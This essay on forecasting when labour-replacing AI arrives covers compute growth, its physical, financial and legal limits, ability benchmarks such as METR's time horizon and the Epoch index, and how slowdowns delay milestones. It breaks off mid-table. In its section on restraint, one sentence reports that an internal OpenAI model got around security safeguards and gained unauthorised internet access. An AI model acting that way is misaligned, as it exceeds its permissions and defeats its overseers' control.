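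Construction still takes time. Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, a sign that demand was growing faster than builders could complete the capacity Anthropic had already ordered. The lead-time argument therefore looks too pessimistic about the next two or three years, because companies have already ordered much of the capacity for that period. It is stronger for the early 2030s, when further growth would depend on chip factories that take four or five years to plan and build.

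### Law and deliberate restraint

US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips, and Chinese chips are only a partial substitute. Epoch AI found in September that Huawei will improve its AI hardware substantially by 2030, but that export controls restrict its most important ways of increasing output. The controls matter a great deal for a forecast about China, but less for the date of the first labour-replacing AI anywhere, because American companies can still buy the most advanced chips.

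Restraint by the leading companies would affect that date more directly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on one Saturday in September, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development.

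*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic then put off pretraining its next model, the main stage of learning from data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It is a small change for a forecast that covers many years. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, a six-week delay causes a one-off reduction of about 13% in the compute of the largest run at any given date.

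Proposals for repeated or permanent limits could do more. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves AI. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Parekh's *AI* (2026) notes that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. But this kind of wait restricts how companies use a finished model, not how many chips they buy. New chips keep arriving during the wait, so the next training run could be as large as before. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also says that pacing doesn't mean halting model training. A rule could therefore slow AI progress while the compute trend continued, and a forecaster who watched only compute would miss the slowdown.

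Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips and devote no more than 15% of their compute to research that makes AI more capable. The company in their example starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its compute for this research a little over fourfold. If its total compute grew 3.5-fold a year, it would make up that cut in about 14 months. This simple calculation agrees with their rough estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an AI-driven acceleration of research by a year.

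Several obstacles make a binding limit uncertain:

- No company wants to slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Anthropic argued in June that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another's compliance, according to Quartz (2026).
- An agreement among American companies might be illegal. Lawfare explains that antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to limit output especially severely.
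- The details are unsettled. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, though he expects governments to attempt it.
- The White House may resist. Its adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026). An executive order in June had provided only for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release, as the Internet Governance Project (2026) reports.

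Opponents also fear that American limits would let China take the lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This argument holds only while Chinese progress depends heavily on American work.

As of early December 2026, companies have delayed training voluntarily, and the only delay with a stated length is six weeks. These delays give a forecaster little reason to lower the expected growth of compute much. But a legal limit is now plausible enough to deserve its own scenario and probability, rather than a small deduction from the growth rate.

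### Signs to watch

The simplest overall check is the size of the largest known training run. To stay on course for 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would need to reach about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2027 and 1.2 × 10^28 by September 2028. Estimates of training compute are often late or missing, so the signs for each limit may appear earlier.

| Limit | Signs that it is starting to bind | Signs that it isn't |
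|---|---|---|
| Power | Finished data centres stand empty while they wait for electricity | OpenAI reaches its planned 10 gigawatts or more in 2027 |
| Chips and memory | Rental prices keep rising while growth in chip sales falls well below 2.5-fold a year | Rental prices fall while sales keep growing |
| Data | New models improve at mathematics and coding but hardly at other work | Reinforcement learning brings gains in work that programs can't easily check |
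| Latency and length of runs | Runs approach a year, or chips in the largest runs spend more time idle | Developers add chips fast enough to make up for runs that no longer get longer |
| Money | Lenders demand more guarantees or higher interest, or AI revenue grows more slowly than spending on compute | Developers borrow without guarantees from their suppliers |
| Lead times | Opening dates slip for sites due in 2027 and 2028, or nobody orders the chip factories needed after 2030 | Large sites open on schedule and new factories start early |
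| Law and restraint | Governments cap compute, or several leading companies accept limits that others can verify | Delays remain voluntary, short and limited to one company at a time |

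## Turning computing power into a forecast of ability

A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute developers will have in 2030 still wouldn't know what their models will be able to do. Moravec and Cotra addressed this problem with estimates of the human brain's computing power. Most forecasters now measure AI ability directly. They score each new model, plot the scores against effective compute or release date, and extend the line to see when it reaches the level they think labour-replacing AI requires. Plotting against release date is simpler, but the trend will continue only if compute and methods keep improving as they have so far.

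Researchers can test such a forecast against each new model, which they could never do with a forecast based on the brain. But the result depends on which measure they use, and the three most common measures give conflicting results for 2026.

### Prediction error

A scaling law for language models typically has the form

error = E + A / C^α

where C is training compute and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Researchers find A and α by fitting the curve to smaller models. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes 11% of the avoidable error, which is the part above E. Developers use such curves to predict how well a large model will do before they pay to train it.

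Companies rarely publish these errors for their leading models. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Its chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of AI's intelligence comes from training better predictors, so their error is the best guide to progress. The figures are given as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct next token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

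Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is very recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that the error of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. The later rate is about seven times the earlier one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

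The comparison looks dramatic partly because OpenAI's error had hardly changed before. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a lot of unused computing power at once. Anthropic's error had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, and it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This favours gw's explanation over a general change in the pace of AI research. It also weakens the suspicion that larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the OpenAI data the same way.

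Prediction error has serious weaknesses as a measure of ability. It depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures aren't comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact, because newer models train more on code and OpenAI tested them on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* eases that concern somewhat, as it found that the choice between code and ordinary web text made little difference for 19 models that anyone can download. In Ivanov's extreme example of how the measure can fail, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise.

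The largest weakness is that the published errors are for models before reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same error. By this measure alone, OpenAI would seem to have made almost no progress from 2023 to late 2025.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges dozens of benchmarks into one score. Benchmarks wear out, because a test that challenged the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. The index gets around this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time:

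expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply results on that benchmark rise with ability. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if other models took both tests, just as examiners can compare pupils who sat different but overlapping papers. The benchmarks listed by Epoch AI include chess puzzles, research-level mathematics, software repairs and office tasks on a computer.

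The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem at length before it answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a year later. That 20-point rise is above the trend, but a single score has an error margin of several points, so it isn't clear that the trend has changed.

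The index's steady yearly rise suggests a simple link to compute, but that link changed in 2024. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as Crox estimated, each tenfold increase has recently come with about 14 more points, compared with about 7 before the change. Epoch AI finds that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, although the growth of training compute didn't nearly double then. A forecaster who fitted the relationship in 2023 would have predicted far too little progress, and one who fits it today has to assume that it won't change again.

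The size of a point on the index has no natural meaning either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the index with temperature, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter. No measure of AI ability has this property, so a straight line on a chart of the index doesn't show that ability grew steadily. The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the gaps between their scores.

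An average also hides uneven progress. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's time horizon is one of the results that go into the index, so agreement between the two is not fully independent evidence.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI ability in units that are easier to picture. An AI's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes successfully half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is the time a person would need, and the model often finished much sooner.

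The first version used about 170 tasks from three collections. One had 66 tasks that take people seconds, such as guessing which file contains a password. Another had software, cybersecurity and machine learning tasks that take from a minute to many hours, and the third had a few research-engineering problems that take about eight hours each. METR paid people with relevant skills to do the tasks and used the average time of those who succeeded as each task's length.

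METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about a hundredth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

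The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale. METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Growth has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about tenfold a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project settled on doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months, or six- to eightfold growth a year. They consider the horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

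Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), and they soon became too short to measure the best models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The gain over Opus 4.5 could therefore have been almost nothing or nearly fourteenfold. For the next model to set a record, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports.

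Longer tasks are expensive to create. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR nevertheless used much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

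METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is much more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people who tried and failed would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

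Even if the growth rate is reliable, difficulty may not rise steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so this unevenness doesn't explain the rapid growth at longer horizons since then.

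The most damaging criticism comes from data on actual work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the Epoch index to estimate the METR horizons of recent models at 80% reliability, and compared them with the horizons observed on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times the observed horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Naam's figures imply that the observed horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

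The comparison is less clear than those ratios suggest. Naam estimated the METR horizons from another index, and nobody could fulfil some of the real requests, because information is missing or the idea doesn't work. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect AI would never reach 80% success, and its measured horizon would be zero. But employers' requests are also sometimes vague or missing information. METR's tasks leave out much of what makes a job hard, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean an AI can replace a person for two days.

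### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

To plot any of these measures against effective compute, a forecaster also needs an estimate of algorithmic progress. Researchers get one by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same result, as Hernandez and Brown did for AlexNet-level performance.

The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, compared hundreds of language models from different years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes the result as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. That is 2.5-fold a year, near the common figure of about threefold. But methods improved as budgets grew, so their effects are hard to separate. Whitfill's 2025 correction for this could lower the total gain about tenfold, which would leave roughly twofold a year.

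*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. The researchers trained small transformers and removed one modern improvement at a time to see how much more compute the model needed. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects partly overlapped. Improvements the researchers didn't test themselves would add less than another factor of ten, so most of the 22,000-fold gain remained unexplained.

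Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers made the models larger. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives 77 times. By 2023, on the same extrapolation, the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the gain the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

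A method can become more valuable without anyone improving it. If its advantage grows with the square root of compute, a developer who quadruples the compute doubles the advantage, and the usual estimates record this as algorithmic progress. However, the evidence comes from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has about 14,000 times as many.

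The distortion also depends on the length of the period measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3-fold. If the company tested both sets of methods at the 2025 scale, the gain might be 2.5-fold. The correction is modest over one year, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers a decade in which training compute grew about ten-million-fold. A forecaster can reasonably assume a threefold gain each year while compute keeps growing fast, but should assume less if that growth stalls.

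### Whether compute is still the right input

OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and o3 (2025) had roughly the same pretraining error, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports scores of 127 and 149 for them on the Epoch index. Epoch AI's own table lists o3 at 147. With either figure, the difference is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Longer thinking also helps models solve harder problems without lowering their prediction error.

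This seems to be a general pattern. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining error leaves out the whole second stage of training. According to Techkoll, Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks large-scale reinforcement learning there greatly raised the index while hardly changing the error. Ivanov estimated that among the 19 downloadable models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, the index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed pretraining error. That is 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best downloadable models, so about half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining.

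The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's error began to fall much faster but the Epoch index showed no break. According to Techkoll, METR hypothesises in a research note that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens when they answer. Under this hypothesis, improvement in that skill could have driven the index while the error was flat, and then slowed as the error fell.

A forecaster who used pretraining compute alone would therefore have missed much of the progress since 2024. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking still need compute, because every attempt at a problem uses inference compute, but the amount of ability a developer gets for each FLOP has changed. Epoch AI points out that different kinds of training turn compute into ability at different rates, and reasoning training has recently had a better rate than pretraining.

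That advantage may be temporary. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and raises this amount until it matches pretraining compute. Compute for reinforcement learning has then grown 99-fold, while the total has only about doubled. After that, reinforcement learning compute cannot grow faster than the total unless pretraining's share shrinks. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* expected growth in the horizon to slow in 2026 or 2027. The Epoch index showed no such slowdown by November 2026, but such a limit could still take effect in 2027.

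The speed-ups at individual companies support the idea of a one-time gain. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger observes that OpenAI's scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which would make sense if they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, the faster growth reflects a new way of using compute, and sustaining it far into the future requires more compute or another new method.

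Compute therefore remains a necessary input, but training compute alone is no longer enough. A forecaster has to estimate pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference separately, and researchers have measured how ability depends on compute far less well for reinforcement learning and inference than for pretraining.

### Whether scaling can produce general ability

Many AI researchers doubt that any amount of compute will be enough with current methods. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

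One argument for this view is that AI learns much less from each example than people do, a difference Cotra also allowed for. Novel situations come up all the time at work, so a system that can't learn from a few cases would keep failing. Sceptics often point to driverless cars, which after years of development mostly operate in selected areas and rely on remote staff in difficult situations.

The usual reply is that AI doesn't have to learn the way people do. A developer can pay for the data once and copy the trained model a million times. AI also works quickly and cheaply enough to try many approaches where a person would try one. Trying many approaches works well if the AI can find out which attempt succeeded.

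The other main argument is that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is. Most use problems with answers that software can grade, unlike most paid work, and developers train their models on the same kinds of problem.

The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the broadest version of the first argument. In 2025, sceptics could still describe language models in mathematics as search tools that helped people find existing results. Since then AI has solved a series of famous open problems, and in early December 2026 Techkoll reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a result that could not have been in its training data. Evidently, an AI that needs a lot of data can still produce new ideas, at least in fields where it can check its work.

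The argument about messy work has held up better. METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on them than on coding. One task was to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the magazine that weak results on open-ended tasks were no surprise.

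These are a few tasks from one organisation, and they don't show whether models are improving more slowly at judgement than at coding or started further behind. If judgement is improving as fast as coding but lags by two years, labour-replacing AI comes about two years later than a forecast based on coding suggests. If judgement hardly improves with more compute, the coding trend can't be used to forecast the date.

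The AAAI question also asked about current approaches, whereas a trend in ability includes the effects of new ones. Reasoning training was new in 2024, and the index began rising faster when it arrived. Someone can doubt that today's methods are enough and still expect labour-replacing AI by 2035, because developers have nine more years to find better ones. But a forecaster who relies on future methods should say so, because their timing is hard to predict.

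### The missing threshold

The hardest step is deciding what score or horizon corresponds to labour-replacing AI. Nobody knows, because no such AI has existed to be tested.

Prediction error is the least useful guide to ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's error falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about five months at the pace since February 2026 and three years at the earlier pace. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. The Epoch index has the same problem. Progress at the recent rate would raise the record score to about 230 by the end of 2030, but no one can say whether a model with that score could run a warehouse.

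One possible threshold is a time horizon of a month, since an AI that could reliably do a month of a professional's work from one set of instructions would be useful in most offices. But people build up knowledge over years in a job, so perhaps the right threshold is a year or a decade. The table shows the year in which the 50% time horizon would reach each length, starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026 and assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

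| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week | 2026 | 2027 |
| One working month | 2027 | 2028 |
| One working year | 2028 | 2030 |
| Ten working years | 2029 | 2032 |

The last threshold is 120 times the second, but using it delays the date by only two to four years because the horizon grows exponentially. If b is 1, requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% would multiply each threshold by about a hundred, which adds a little over two years at the faster pace and almost four at the slower one.

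Experienced forecasters change their thresholds on thin evidence because they have nothing better. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Thresholds for other kinds of work are harder to set, since METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.

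For most other jobs, we can only guess how the horizon relates to the work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers. That conclusion needs evidence that a long horizon in software carries over to jobs such as nursing, sales or management. If it doesn't, no row of the table gives a date for labour-replacing AI, even if the trend in coding continues.

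## Calculating how the date moves when computing growth slows

Nobody knows how much compute labour-replacing AI requires, but a forecaster can still work out how far a slowdown would delay it for any given requirement. The table shows the wait at three rates of compute growth if, for illustration, it takes a thousand times the effective compute of today's best models. The rates are 4.3-fold a year, the long-run growth of training runs; 2.5-fold, the recent growth in AI chip sales; and 1.4-fold, roughly what better price-performance would add if spending stopped growing. Each wait comes from multiplying the growth in compute by algorithmic progress, then applying the waiting-time formula.

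| Growth in compute per year | No algorithmic progress | Steady threefold progress | Progress slows in proportion to compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold | 4.3 → 4.7 years | 4.3 × 3 = 12.9 → 2.7 years | 4.3 × 3 = 12.9 → 2.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 → 7.5 years | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 → 3.4 years | 2.5 × 2.0 = 5.0 → 4.3 years |
| 1.4-fold | 1.4 → 20.5 years | 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 → 4.8 years | 1.4 × 1.3 = 1.8 → 11.7 years |

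"In proportion" refers to growth measured in orders of magnitude. If computing growth slows from 4.3-fold a year (0.63 orders of magnitude) to 2.5-fold (0.40), it runs at 63% of its earlier pace. Algorithmic progress then also runs at 63% of its usual pace, so a threefold yearly gain becomes a twofold one.

The drastic slowdown to 1.4-fold growth in compute delays the date by only about two years if algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless, but by nine if algorithmic progress slows along with compute. The date's sensitivity to computing trends therefore depends mostly on whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute.

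If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, a slowdown in compute growth from 4.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year makes the wait 4.3 times as long, whatever the size of the gap or the initial rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for improvements in algorithms and data together, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold, the thousandfold gap would close in 1.8 years if compute kept growing 4.3-fold a year. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the gap would close in 2.6 years if algorithms and data kept improving at the same rate, and in 8 years if their improvement slowed in proportion.

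Growth probably won't slow abruptly, because more capacity is already on order. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year for two more years and 1.4-fold a year after that, the thousandfold gap closes in 3.3 years with steady algorithmic progress, or in 5 years if that progress slows in proportion to compute growth. A slowdown also makes the date more sensitive to errors in the estimated requirement. If the true gap is ten-thousandfold, the wait in the proportional case rises from 5 years to 8.9, whereas without a slowdown the extra factor of ten would add less than a year.

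### Whether better methods need more compute

Compute for AI has grown fast throughout the deep learning era, so there is only indirect evidence about what would happen to algorithmic progress if compute stopped growing.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which traced most of the gains it could explain to methods that help more at larger scale, shows that growth in compute can easily be mistaken for better methods. For example, a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, makes a transformer about twice as efficient at any size. Suppose a company trains larger and larger models of this kind without changing the design. Their efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, an older design, but would stay at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. Anyone who projected the 63% rate into a period of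 constant compute would therefore wrongly predict further gains.

Researchers may also need large experiments to discover good methods. An idea that would greatly improve a large model can look useless in a small one, and the reverse happens too. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations work well at small scale but not at large scale.

By contrast, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found substantial progress at a fixed amount of compute. They trained small models from scratch, combining published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP per training run, newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Measured jointly, the two made training 1.57 times as efficient each year. If methods kept improving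 at that rate regardless of compute, the slowest case in the table would take 8.8 years.

That experiment is a limited guide to a slowdown. Most of the text collections are selections from the same web pages, and better selection can't improve a fixed stock of text forever. Patel and Han also expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Finally, the people who developed those methods had growing computing budgets at the time, even though the final comparison didn't require a growing budget.

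Epoch AI also notes that leading models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But the companies' total compute, including what they used for experiments, was still growing quickly, so this doesn't show that progress would continue if growth in total compute slowed.

The truth probably lies between the steady and the proportional cases. If half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, the slowest case takes 6.8 years. There is no strong evidence for exactly half, but no one has yet given a good enough argument for choosing either extreme.

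### A model in which algorithmic progress depends on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the proportional case for METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced for economic growth in general, describes how fast algorithms improve. E is experiment compute, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

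The second equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input that matters. This is a fair approximation if researchers have plenty of ideas and too few chips to test them. But the assumption also rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Every improvement in algorithms raises A and makes the next improvement harder, so experiment compute has to keep growing to maintain the pace. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stops growing, algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly.

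The first equation can be simplified with two observations. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate, and so did the compute that developers used for training and experiments. Under the model, both can be true only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, then

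growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

The growth rate of the time horizon is a constant multiple of the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth a year. If the horizon previously doubled every seven months, it would then double every 14.

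Including researchers in the calculation changes this result only slightly. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would cut growth in the horizon by about 45%. Companies might also hire more slowly when they buy fewer chips, which would bring the figure closer to 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each have models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

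Whitfill and colleagues then fitted lines to 30 data points, using one slope for all the lines and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R-squared of 0.906). The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest. Replacing actual compute with the amount a well-balanced training run would have needed raised the R-squared to 0.949.

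The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it supports only the half of the model that describes what happens when compute grows and algorithms stay the same. The whole forecast depends on the untested assumption that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. The steady growth since 2019 doesn't test this assumption, because both trends would have looked just as straight if algorithms had improved at a constant rate for some other reason, such as the growing number of researchers.

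More recent data fit the proportional rule poorly. The horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four, so its growth rate rose by about three quarters. Compute growth didn't speed up nearly that much, so the shift to reinforcement learning is probably the reason. The rule may still describe the effect of slower compute growth between such changes in training method, but it can't predict when the next change will come.

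### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported by The Information. Under these projections, OpenAI's compute would keep growing at about its past rate until 2028, then grow more slowly. AI would then be able to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the trend simply continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

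The delay grows with difficulty because an easy milestone arrives before the slowdown has had much effect, while a hard one falls mostly in the slow period. If growth falls to a fraction *r* of its earlier rate at time *S*, a milestone that the old trend puts at a later time *T* arrives at

new date = S + (T − S) / r

If progress drops to a third of its pace at the start of 2029, a milestone due at the start of 2030 arrives two years late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives six years late.

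These dates are already outdated because Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026. From that starting point, even the older seven-month doubling time would put one-month tasks within reach in 2028, before the projected slowdown could delay them much. The table uses the formula with this newer starting point and a horizon growth rate that falls to 30% of its earlier value at the start of 2029. The proportional rule implies that fall if growth in compute drops from 4.3-fold to about 1.55-fold a year.

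| Task length at 50% reliability | Doubling every 4 months | The same with a slowdown | Doubling every 7 months | The same with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
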